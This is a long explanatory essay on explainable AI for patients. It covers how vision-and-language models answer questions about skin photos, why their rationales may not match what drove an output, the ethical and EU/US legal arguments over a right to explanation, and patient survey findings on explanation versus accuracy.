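# Explanations from multimodal AI for patients and other high-stakes users: why they are needed and which formats suit each domain

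## Vision-and-language models and what people ask when they ask why

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of its methods were developed for systems that take a single kind of input, such as a table of loan applications or a stack of X-rays. Multimodal AI combines several kinds. Its most familiar form is the vision-and-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way. People send them photographs of rashes, products and street crossings, and then act on the answers.

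Health questions make up a good part of this use. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026, a quarter reported using chatbots to diagnose symptoms. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all of those who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. Skin problems are well suited to these tools because a phone camera can capture much of the evidence. *Dermatology “AI Babylon”* (2026) describes users who upload photos of their skin and ask for an assessment.

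Suppose a woman photographs a dark mole on her forearm and asks a vision-and-language model, "What is this?" The model's reply begins "Possibly melanoma", and she asks, "Why?"

### From photograph to answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-and-language models, divides their work into three stages: encoding the inputs as numbers, reasoning over those numbers, and decoding the result into an output.

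The photograph starts as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its colour. A component called the visual encoder cuts the grid into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side. It flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 × 3) and converts the list into a vector, a fixed-length row of numbers that represents the patch. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 such vectors. Further layers combine these vectors, so the vector for a patch on the edge of the mole also contains information about the skin around it.

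The woman's question becomes vectors too, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). A mapping network then converts the image vectors into the form the language model uses for text. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this network as one of the three main parts of a current model, alongside the visual encoder and the language model. The language model receives the image vectors followed by the question vectors as one sequence. Its attention layers update each vector with a weighted blend of the others, so the word "this" in her question can take up information from the patches that show the mole.

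The answer comes out one token at a time. For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes the probability that this token comes next:

p(answer | image, question) = p(w₁ | image, question) × p(w₂ | image, question, w₁) × p(w₃ | image, question, w₁, w₂) × …

The model picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs again, so each new token depends on the image, the question and the tokens already generated (*DEX-AR*, 2026). Once the reply includes the word "melanoma", that word is part of the input for everything generated after it.

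When she asks "Why?", the model has no record of its reasons to consult. It runs the same procedure again, with its earlier reply added to the input, and produces a likely continuation. That continuation may mention an irregular border. The border may have led to the first answer, or the phrase may just be what usually follows the word "melanoma" in medical writing. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps affect the answer, but they are also generated text.

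### Why the computation does not read as reasons

Whoever runs the model can record every number in it. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, imagine such a record for a diagnostic network that outputs a 77% chance of condition X, a 10% chance of Y and a 13% chance of something it cannot classify. They grant that the record would be a complete explanation, but think it would be useless in all but the simplest cases because there are too many numbers and many of them match nothing that people have a name for. For instance, a certain texture in one corner of an X-ray may strongly affect the output. The mole computation probably has no single number that stands for "ragged edge".

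Attention weights look more promising because they give the share each patch contributes to each update. Agarwal (2025) argues in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* that these weights show where information travels but not what determined the output. A researcher can sometimes mask a heavily weighted region of an image and get the same answer.

Training does little to prevent this. *Logit Lens Supervision* observes that the standard training objective scores the model on the next word and does not reward it for preserving what the image contained. Agarwal gives an illustrative example of the danger, in which a model receives a chest X-ray and a clinical note and outputs "pneumonia", although a clinician finds no sign of it on the X-ray. One display highlights the lungs and another highlights words in the note, so both inputs appear to have affected the output. But the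 phrase "common cold" drove the output, and the X-ray played no part. The same could happen with the mole. If the woman had added "my father died of melanoma", the model might have given the same reply to an unrelated photograph.

Agarwal also argues that the tools researchers use to trace computations inside language models do not carry over to multimodal ones. That was a fair description in 2025. *DEX-AR* and *Logit Lens Supervision* offer newer methods made for vision-and-language models, so the gap is narrowing for researchers, but a patient using a phone still gets only the text.

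### Seven questions behind one "why"

Even a perfect account of the computation might not be what the woman wants. Ploug and Holm borrow a point from the philosopher John Passmore: if an adult asks why Jones died, "All men are mortal" is no explanation, because the asker knew that already. What counts as an explanation depends on what the person knows and what she is trying to find out. She could be asking any of these:

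| What she may mean by "why" | What the question is about |
|---|---|
| What in the picture led to this? | The model |
| How sure is it? | The model, and how common the disease is |
| What does "melanoma" mean? | The disease |
| Why this and not a harmless mole? | The disease and the model |
| What would change the answer? | The model, or the mole itself |
| What should I do now? | The next step |
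| Who answers for a mistake? | The people and companies behind the output |

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) gave designers of AI products nine categories of user question, based on what the explanation methods then available could answer. The categories cover the system's input (meaning its training data), its output, its performance, how it works overall, why it gave this result, why it didn't give another, what would happen if the input changed, what would produce a different result ("how to be that") and what could change without altering the result ("how to still be this"). The researchers then asked 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM what users want to know. Of the 170 user questions they collected, 46 fell outside the nine categories. One designer said users' uncertainty went beyond the model's logic to "what do I need to do with this output".

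The list has a bias that matters for patients. It started from what algorithms could supply, and it drew users' questions from designers rather than from users themselves, a limitation that *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) also notes. The "Output" category can be read broadly enough to include what a diagnosis means, but none of the nine categories covers who is responsible for a mistake.

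The most familiar question in explainable AI is "What in the picture led to this?" Only evidence about the model's computation on that particular picture can answer it. Liao and colleagues list several methods that address a single output. Ploug and Holm therefore overstate their complaint that current methods mostly describe which features matter to a system in general, when a patient wants to know about her own case.

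To know how sure the model is, she needs the share of moles it flags as possible melanoma that turn out to be melanoma, which depends on how rare the disease is. The probability in the formula above is for a word in a sentence, and a model can assign "melanoma" a high probability as the next word after "Possibly" even when the mole is unlikely to be one. *Multiclass Classification of Pigmented Skin Lesions Using a Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) cites a figure of 11.6% for adults with more than 50 acquired moles each, compared with an estimated 325,000 new melanomas worldwide in 2020. In an invented example, one photographed mole in 100 is melanoma, and the model flags 90% of melanomas and 10% of harmless moles. Out of 1,000 photographs, it flags 9 of the 10 melanomas and 99 of the 990 harmless moles, so 9 of the 108 flagged moles, or about 8%, are melanoma.

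Actual accuracy varies widely between products. None of the ten skin cancer apps in ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) met the accuracy benchmarks, while LaGrego's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports on a model that beat less experienced clinicians.

If she is asking what melanoma is, how the model works is irrelevant, and the answer is the same for every patient. Melanoma is a type of skin cancer. *Evaluating GPT-5 for Melanoma Detection Using Dermoscopic Images* (2025) reports that it causes nearly 75% of skin cancer deaths but has a five-year survival rate close to 99% when doctors find it early.

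People tend to ask "Why this and not a harmless mole?" when the result surprises them. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) links "why not" questions to unexpected outputs, and Ploug and Holm give the example of a patient whose neighbour has the same symptoms but a different diagnosis. Part of the answer is medical. The warning signs that ABC News reproduces from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run from A to E: asymmetry, a jagged border, uneven colour, a diameter larger than a pea, and evolution over weeks or months. The other part is whether any of these signs influenced the model. A doctor reaches a diagnosis by comparing rival explanations, so the doctor has already considered the reasons against a harmless mole. Ploug and Holm point out that most AI systems make no such explicit comparison. A vision-and-language model will readily write one on request, but it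 doesn't show how the model reached its first answer.

The question "What would change the answer?" works differently in the mole case than in the usual examples. For a rejected loan applicant, the useful answer is the smallest change they could feasibly make. The woman cannot smooth the border of her mole. She can take a sharper photograph in better light, but if the output flips, she has learned only about the model, not about her skin. A change in the mole over the next month would be medical evidence, regardless of the model's output.

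Her next step depends more on the stakes than on the model, and an 8% chance of melanoma is reason enough to see a doctor. Dermatologist Angela Lamb told ABC News that she recommends seeing a primary care doctor and getting a referral to a dermatologist, who can decide on a biopsy. Google Research's *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (2026) measures the ability to name a condition separately from the ability to choose what to do about it.

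Explanation methods were never built to answer questions about responsibility. Ploug and Holm's list of reasonable patient questions includes who developed the AI and whether there are conflicts of interest. They argue that a suspicious patient often needs a way to contest the result, perhaps through a second opinion, more than she needs an explanation. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes two lawsuits against OpenAI. A Florida man who suffered a pulmonary embolism alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly killed him. The family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy is suing for wrongful death.

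Ploug and Holm say health professionals should find out what puzzles a patient. The woman with the phone has no professional to help her, so she must work that out alone.

### Trust and correct reliance

She is a *lay user*, someone without professional training in the matter they have to decide. Lacking that training is different from lacking technical knowledge of AI. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) counts both laypeople and doctors as non-technical users, but a dermatologist who knows nothing about neural networks can still look at the mole and overrule the output. The woman can see that the mole is dark but cannot tell whether that matters. *What's the Difference?* (2026), on voice assistants for self-diagnosis, argues that lay users have little independent basis for checking a recommendation, so the system sways them more easily and they are less likely to notice when it is wrong.

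The *stakes* are what a person could lose from a wrong decision. A missed melanoma can kill her, while a needless appointment only takes up an afternoon.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what drove the output. "The border is irregular" is faithful if the border moved the model towards "melanoma", but not if the remark about her father did. *Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation sounds right to its reader. The sentence about the border sounds right in both cases, so she can't tell whether it is faithful.

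*Trust* is a person's belief that she can depend on the system. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, and *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects typical items, such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?" *Reliance* is following the output in a decision. The woman relies on "Possibly melanoma" if she books an appointment because of it. *Overreliance* is following a wrong output, such as staying at home because the model called a melanoma "harmless". *Calibration* is the match between how confident a person is and how often she is right. A well-calibrated person who feels 90% sure of her decisions about moles is right about nine times in ten.

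Liao and colleagues found that product teams worried mainly about users who trust too little, and warned that raising trust is not the same as matching it to a system's real ability. An example with invented numbers shows how far the two can differ. A hundred people each use an app to photograph a different mole. The app's model is right about 70 of the moles and wrong about 30, and each person either follows the output or does the opposite. One version of the app gives only the answer. The other adds a fluent written rationale for it that sounds equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong.

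| | Bare answer | Answer with rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| People who follow a right output (of 70) | 56 | 66 |
| People who follow a wrong output (of 30) | 6 | 24 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 80 | 72 |
| Average confidence in the decision | 80% | 90% |

With the rationale, trust rises and ten more people follow good advice, but eighteen more follow bad advice, so right decisions fall from 80 to 72. Calibration also worsens, because people who were 80% confident and right 80% of the time are now 90% confident and right 72% of the time. With only a trust questionnaire, the rationale would have looked like an improvement. Even the count of right decisions understates the harm if some of those eighteen people have a melanoma that the app called harmless.

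## Whether patients are owed an explanation

In the hypothetical app above, a written rationale raised trust but reduced the number of correct decisions. So people's liking for explanations doesn't establish whether anyone has a duty to give them. If a doctor, hospital or company owes a patient an explanation, then withholding it wrongs her, even if the diagnosis is correct.

Ethicists, doctors and lawyers have argued for years about whether patients are owed an explanation. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and presented their arguments as pairs of claims and rebuttals. They found no consensus and no trend towards either side. One camp follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explainability to the four standard principles of medical ethics (autonomy,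 doing good, avoiding harm and justice). The other follows the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more. He thinks doctors can responsibly use a *black box*, a system whose reasons neither they nor their patients can understand, if testing has shown that it works.

Arguments that patients are owed an explanation usually rest on consent, trust, the power to contest a decision or the need to catch errors. Each calls for a different kind of explanation.

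### Consent

The argument from informed consent has four steps:

1. A doctor may treat a competent patient only with her consent.
2. Her consent counts only if she understands what matters to the choice.
3. When an AI output lies behind the diagnosis or the proposed treatment, the reasons for that output matter to the choice.
4. The doctor therefore owes her those reasons.

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that flags a nodule on a lung scan and assigns an 87% probability that it is malignant. The patient asks why the computer thinks it's cancer. The radiologist has a score and a heat map but can't answer the question with either.

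Blackman and Veerapen quote the objection that consent has never required this much explanation. London's examples support it, since doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked and still do not know exactly why lithium steadies mood. Patients consent to such drugs based on their risks and benefits. Blackman and Veerapen extend the point to diagnosis, where doctors identify some conditions by ruling out the alternatives and call others idiopathic because nobody knows their cause. They cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom, yet they found nothing in the literature on whether such patients can give informed consent. They therefore suspect that requiring explanations from AI is a double standard.

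Comparing black-box AI with doctors who cannot explain a disease confuses the cause of the disease with the grounds for diagnosing it. A doctor who diagnoses idiopathic scarring of the lungs cannot say what caused the scars but can point to them on the scan. Doctors who diagnose by exclusion can list what they ruled out and how. In Ploug and Holm's example, a patient who asks why he has lung cancer is told, "Probably because you have 60 pack-years of smoking." This is a good answer, although it leaves out what happened in his cells. A black box provides neither the cause nor the grounds. Blackman and Veerapen quote a similar argument that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which factors led her to choose it, and would choose differently for a patient unlike those in the trials.

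Blackman and Veerapen also pose a dilemma about treatment. If the doctor has other knowledge to go on, she can explain her own reasoning without the AI's. Without such knowledge, she could not assess the AI's explanation anyway. But many cases fall between the two. A radiologist who overlooked a nodule can still judge it once the AI marks its location.

The consent argument therefore holds, but it supports a weaker claim than its fourth step, because nothing the patient needs requires looking inside the network. She needs the grounds for her diagnosis, which doctors can often explain in their own words. She also needs the facts that Ankolekar lists for a useful explanation: what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it performs badly, and what the alternatives are. The 87% is useful to her only if about 87 in 100 nodules with that score turn out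 to be malignant, which the developer can check but she cannot.

When a system ranks treatments, patients are also owed an explanation of what the ranking maximises. A system that ranks them by expected survival may put chemotherapy first for a man who would rather have a few good months at home. Blackman and Veerapen report the argument that such rankings override a patient's own values, and the rebuttal that the fault lies in giving him no choice, not in the algorithm's opacity. The rebuttal is right that opacity isn't at fault, but he still can't choose well unless someone tells him that the ranking maximises survival.

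### Contesting a decision

A patient who believes a decision is wrong should be able to challenge it, and to do so she has to identify the fault. If the hospital cannot give its reasons, she cannot do this, and her right to object is useless. This matters most when hospitals ration care. Someone refused a place on a transplant list needs to know the rule that put other people ahead of her, and a second diagnosis would help little because the dispute is about priority.

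Ploug and Holm defend the right to contest a diagnosis but doubt that explanation methods do much to support it. In their account, patients ask questions because they want more certainty before a serious decision, are surprised by the result, or suspect that something is wrong with the process. Ploug and Holm list eleven questions a patient could reasonably ask a doctor who has used AI. Only four are plain requests for an explanation, and only one of those is about the AI's advice. Others concern how good the system is, whether it is racially biased, and what alternatives the doctor considered.

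Even a correct answer can miss the point of a question. In one of Ploug and Holm's examples, a patient asks why the hospital used a contrast agent for her ultrasound scan and is told how the agent reflects sound waves, when she wanted to know whether the doctors suspected cancer. Ploug and Holm conclude that current explanation methods give patients part of an answer, the answer to another question or no explanation at all. Any explanation that reaches the patient has been simplified twice, first by the method and then by the professional who passes it on. Ploug and Holm drew up their questions by reflection, without interviewing patients, so the list doesn't show how often people ask them. The questions are reasonable, though, and their claim depends only on that.

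In their view, contesting a diagnosis requires more than an explanation and may sometimes involve a right to a second opinion. Blackman and Veerapen quote the view that in lawsuits, court experts will need the training records, test results and regulatory file more than any explanation the system produces.

But a second opinion is independent only if the second doctor doesn't consult the same model. Some errors can also be found only by examining the reasons for the model's output. Ploug and Holm themselves imagine a patient who learns that the model gives heavy weight to a test result, but knows she never had the test.

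Blackman and Veerapen accept a limited version of the argument. They think fairness and European fundamental rights rule out a black box that decides alone, but that when a doctor makes the decision, the patient can challenge the doctor. That works as long as the doctor has her own reasons, and a doctor who has simply deferred to the AI has none to give. Ankolekar cites a study in which wrong AI suggestions pulled radiologists reading mammograms towards the wrong diagnosis, however experienced they were.

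### Catching errors

The woman with the mole knows things that her photograph doesn't show. Perhaps the mole bled last week, or she has had it since childhood. If an explanation showed her what the output was based on, she might notice that an important fact was missing or false and prevent a mistake.

In the standard example, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. London replies that the model was correct about the risk under the care patients normally received, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. He would test each system for the exact decision it is meant to support. That is sound advice, but ordinary testing could easily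 have missed this fault. Test data from the same hospitals would include asthmatic patients who had received the same extra care, so the model would score well. Finding the fault required examining how the model used asthma in its predictions.

An expert made that discovery about the whole model, whereas a patient sees one output. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods give false reassurance about individual cases, and Ploug and Holm take two points from them. The first is that an explanation simplifies the computation, so it can hide something important. The second is that a heat map shows where in the image the model was sensitive, but not which feature there mattered. If the map highlights the mole, the woman may conclude that the model examined it properly, but the map would look much the same if the model had responded to a reflection of her phone's flash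 on the mole.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* answers this criticism. A separate step produces post hoc explanations after the model's output. The article accepts that they only approximate the model's reasoning, but argues that they can still improve people's working understanding of a system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Experiments are needed to test whether they do. The defence also concerns clinicians, who, unlike the woman, can compare a highlighted region with what they see.

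A simpler way to use what she knows is to show her the inputs. A list such as "one photograph, no reported change, no family history" is exact and needs no access to the model's computation, and she can correct it quickly. Better still, the system can ask her questions. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, starts with questions about the patient's history and the physical examination, then orders tests and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. Good questions bring out much of what an explanation would have prompted her to volunteer, but they miss facts that nobody thought to ask about, so she still has reason to see the list.

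### Trust

Patients have to trust their care enough to describe embarrassing symptoms and take the treatment. Some argue that doctors should explain decisions to patients, because people may hesitate to trust a decision that nobody can explain to them.

The usual objection is that patients will trust an accurate system without an explanation. Blackman and Veerapen cite research in which the public trusted accurate systems more than understandable ones. Patients also rely on their doctors' judgement of the tools, and Ploug and Holm expect that many, perhaps most, will accept a diagnosis without asking for reasons. Defenders of explanation answer that trust in a doctor doesn't automatically extend to a machine the doctor consults. A patient might trust her dermatologist completely and still object to software making part of the decision.

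Building trust is the weakest justification for a duty to explain. If the purpose of an explanation were to produce trust, a fluent but false explanation would fulfil the duty, and so would a reassuring manner. A patient can reasonably demand evidence that lets her judge whether to trust the system. Error rates provide some of this evidence. An explanation of her own case adds to it only if explanations of wrong outputs look different from explanations of correct ones.

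### When the AI is usually right

London's strongest point is about cost. If doctors reject an accurate tool because they can't explain it, and use a less accurate one that they can explain, some patients will go undiagnosed. Blackman and Veerapen give the argument a mathematical form. Let F be the set of all possible algorithms for a task, E the explainable ones among them, and A(f) the accuracy of algorithm f. Since E is a part of F,

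max A(f) over E ≤ max A(f) over F.

The best explainable algorithm can be at most as accurate as the best algorithm overall, so requiring explainability can only reduce accuracy or leave it unchanged.

The inequality is true but establishes little, because the loss in accuracy could be zero and nobody searches the whole of F. Blackman and Veerapen themselves report the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's view that interpretable models need not predict worse than deep networks. More importantly, the inequality applies only to a demand that the model itself be simple enough to understand. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and their colleagues distinguish that demand from post hoc explanation. In their terms, as HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports, an interpretable system makes decisions with a transparent function, while "explainable" AI leaves the decisions to a black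 box and uses a second function to approximate its outputs. Adding that second function to a vision-and-language model doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but the function may describe the model wrongly, which a later section discusses.

Recent results make London's point about cost more pressing. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* in which MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the details:

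| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. If the complex cases were representative, a hospital that refused the system because it is opaque, and left generalists to work alone with textbooks and the internet, would make 47 fewer correct diagnoses in every 100 hard cases. The benefits of explanation could not plausibly outweigh that loss.

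But the study compared the system with individual generalists, though hospitals would normally refer such cases to specialists or teams. It measured diagnoses in simulations and did not follow any patients. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. By London's own standard, which calls for proof in the setting where doctors will use the tool, the system merits a trial but is not yet ready for routine care. Accuracy also tends to drop in new settings. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed eye specialists in development but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

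Suppose the trial goes well and the accuracy holds. Whether an explanation can still help people catch errors then depends on how often they would overrule the system wrongly. Let a be the share of outputs that are right, c the share of wrong outputs that a person catches, s the share of those catches that she replaces with the right answer, and r the share of right outputs that she mistakenly rejects. Overruling on the basis of explanations beats simply following the system only if

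(1 − a) × c × s > a × r.

If a = 0.83 and we assume, for illustration, that she catches half the errors and finds the right answer in half of those cases, the left side is 0.17 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0425, so she can wrongly reject at most about 5% of correct outputs. If the system is right 99% of the time, the limit falls to about one in 400. Few people could manage that, and Blackman and Veerapen cite findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. The odds improve if a doubtful explanation leads to another test instead of a different diagnosis, because a needless test usually does less harm than a wrong diagnosis.

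So the argument that explanations help catch errors weakens as systems improve, but the arguments from consent and contestation don't. A patient correctly diagnosed with cancer still has to choose between treatments, and she can't judge from a correct risk score whether the hospital's rule for rationing beds is fair. She may also need to know what else her symptoms could mean, and systems that usually name the right disease may be poor at identifying the alternatives. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which language models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but weaker at listing other possible ones. Blackman and Veerapen quote another argument, unrelated to accuracy, that a patient who understands how her doctor arrived at bad news may find it easier to accept, and keeps some dignity.

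### What EU law gives a patient

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with explanation in two articles that people often confuse. One of them, Article 22, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on her or affects her to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with her explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let her get a human to intervene, state her view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and, in either case, safeguards for her rights.

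Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention explanations. Recital 71 does, but recitals are non-binding parts of the preamble, so critics long denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Article 15(1)(h) gives a person the right to ask whether an organisation makes automated decisions about her and, at least for decisions under Article 22, to demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences for her.

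The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a bad risk. The court held that Article 15 gives her a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result. The credit company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor an account of every step is enough. A counterfactual explanation, showing how far different data would have changed the result, may be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

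The obstacle for most patients is that the legal right to an explanation covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Ankolekar points out that a doctor normally makes the final decision, so the human oversight meant to protect patients may also remove their legal claim to an explanation. In the earlier *SCHUFA* ruling (C-634/21, December 2023), the court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it. A lawyer could argue the same about a malignancy score that radiologists almost always follow, but neither ruling concerned medicine.

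The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, has its own right to explanation in Article 86. The right covers decisions that a deployer, such as a hospital, makes on the basis of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Ankolekar describes the Act more broadly, as requiring those who deploy high-risk systems to give affected people clear and meaningful explanations.

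Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, systems that price health insurance, and systems for emergency triage. It does not include diagnostic software as such. A program that reads lung scans normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not through Annex III, so Article 86 does not apply to it.

The timetable has changed as well. Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026 that, in the view of Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, mostly bought Brussels more time. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives the new dates, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, puts full effect in 2028. For the duties that bear on explanation, the position in December 2026 is this:

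| Duty | Who benefits | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50: tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | Anyone using a chatbot | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 13: make high-risk systems clear enough for deployers to interpret the output | Hospitals and other deployers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products |
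| Article 26(11): tell people that an Annex III system helps to decide about them | Patients and other affected people | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86: explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Patients and other affected people | Unclear |

The Act's structure leaves it unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. Under the original timetable, the article applies from 2 August 2026. It is outside Chapter III, which contains the duties for high-risk systems and is the target of the postponement, so read literally, it already applies. But the rule that makes an Annex III system "high-risk" is in Chapter III, so a hospital could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

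These rules give the woman with the mole almost nothing. A chatbot's "Possibly melanoma" is information that she acts on herself, and probably not a decision about her under Article 22. She can request her own data, and the provider must make sure she knows that she is talking to a machine. The lung patient has a claim under the GDPR only if a court extends *SCHUFA* to her radiologist. Once Article 86 clearly applies, a patient whom an emergency triage system sends to the back of the queue will have the strongest claim of the patients discussed here.

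Where a right to an explanation does exist, the legal texts don't fully define it. Neither law specifies who must be able to understand the explanation, though Ankolekar cites figures of 22% to 58% for the share of EU citizens who have difficulty with the health information they need. *Dun & Bradstreet* requires the principles "actually applied", but does not specify how closely a post hoc approximation must match the model. Its counterfactual option suits a credit file, where income and debts are separate entries. With a photograph, it is unclear whether changing a piece of data would mean changing a pixel, making the mole paler or using a picture of another person's arm. Article 86 doesn't define "clear and meaningful" or specify how the hospital should explain a system whose workings only the developer knows. Ankolekar proposes judging explanations by whether patients can use them, but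 no provision discussed here requires anyone to measure that.

### The US rule on test results

US federal law gives patients quick access to their records but no right to have someone explain them. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits "information blocking", meaning practices that interfere with access to electronic health information. The rule implementing this ban took effect in April 2021 for a core set of data and expanded in October 2022 to electronic health information generally.

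Under official guidance, a clinic probably breaks the rule if its policy is to hold results back so that a doctor can review them or tell the patient first. Many hospitals therefore release results to patients' online accounts immediately, although the rule does not explicitly require this for every result. A clinician can delay a result to prevent harm, but for a patient's own results the danger must normally be to someone's life or physical safety, and distress is not enough.

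The Cures Act does not require anyone to explain the result, whether or not AI had a part in it. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* called for explanations that are valid, meaningful and useful to the people affected, but it was never binding. If the woman has her mole removed, the pathology report may reach her phone days before her dermatologist calls. She can paste it into a chatbot and ask what it means, but the Act gives her no right to an explanation of the chatbot's answer either.

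## What patients say they want explained

Most of the arguments above come from philosophers, doctors and lawyers. When researchers asked patients and the public directly, the answers seemed to conflict. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) describes a survey in which dermatology patients chose between hypothetical AI systems. The quality of a system's explanations counted for 26.6% in their choices and its accuracy for 20.6%. But *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries in which 86% of jurors voted for the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and 92% for the most accurate one for matching donor kidneys, even though neither system gave any explanation.

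Both sets of figures are correct, but the two methods present people with very different choices.

### Choosing between imaginary systems

A *conjoint survey* measures what people value through the choices they make. In *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Screening*, for example, participants saw 12 sets of three imaginary screenings that differed in provider, cost and waiting time, and picked one from each set. Someone who keeps accepting a longer wait to get a particular provider shows that the provider matters more to her than the wait. Participants don't have to say what they care about, so they have less reason to give the answer that sounds respectable.

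A statistical model then gives each level of each attribute a number, called its part-worth, so that people tend to pick the option with the highest total. The importance of an attribute is its share of the overall spread:

importance = (highest part-worth − lowest part-worth) ÷ (sum of these differences over all attributes)

The dermatology survey covered 178 patients and 115 dermatologists. The AI systems offered to patients differed in five ways: how doctors would use the AI, how accurate it was, how much it explained its assessment, who could understand that assessment, and what data it used. If all five had mattered equally, each would have scored 20%. Patients gave accuracy about that weight and explanation somewhat more.

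These weights depend on which levels of each attribute the researchers offer. In an invented example, the part-worths spread over 1.3 for explanation, 1.0 for accuracy and 2.6 for the other three attributes together. Explanation's weight is then 1.3 ÷ 4.9, or 27%, and accuracy's is 1.0 ÷ 4.9, or 20%. If the researchers had included a dangerously inaccurate system, the spread for accuracy might have grown to 2.5. Accuracy's weight would then be 39% and explanation's 20%, even though patients' preferences had not changed.

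In the real survey, the system's accuracy was worse than, equal to, or better than the average dermatologist's. The levels for explanation ranged from a system that shows both its criteria and the relevant parts of the image to one that doesn't explain individual cases and that no trial had shown to use biologically relevant structures. A patient who avoids that last system may want an explanation, or she may suspect that it relies on the wrong things and will make mistakes. Some of the 26.6% is therefore probably concern about accuracy.

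*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a Danish conjoint survey, limited the range of accuracy in another way, by setting the lowest level at the performance of a trained professional. The assumption was that any AI introduced in health care would perform at least that well. Respondents never had to avoid a bad system, so accuracy had less room to affect their choices.

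The choice of levels can't fully explain why patients ranked explanation above accuracy, because dermatologists saw the same levels for both and ranked accuracy (33%) above explanation (20%). One possible reason is that dermatologists can examine the mole themselves and patients can't. Experience with AI didn't make patients less interested in explanations. Hekler and Buettner report that among patients with such experience, explanation scored 29.5% and accuracy 16.0%.

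The survey also found that about 42% of patients considered a system unacceptable if neither they nor their doctor could follow its assessment, and 37% consistently ruled out systems that did not explain individual cases. These figures are easier to interpret than the weights, but many respondents had already had a melanoma and may not think like other patients.

### Five days of evidence

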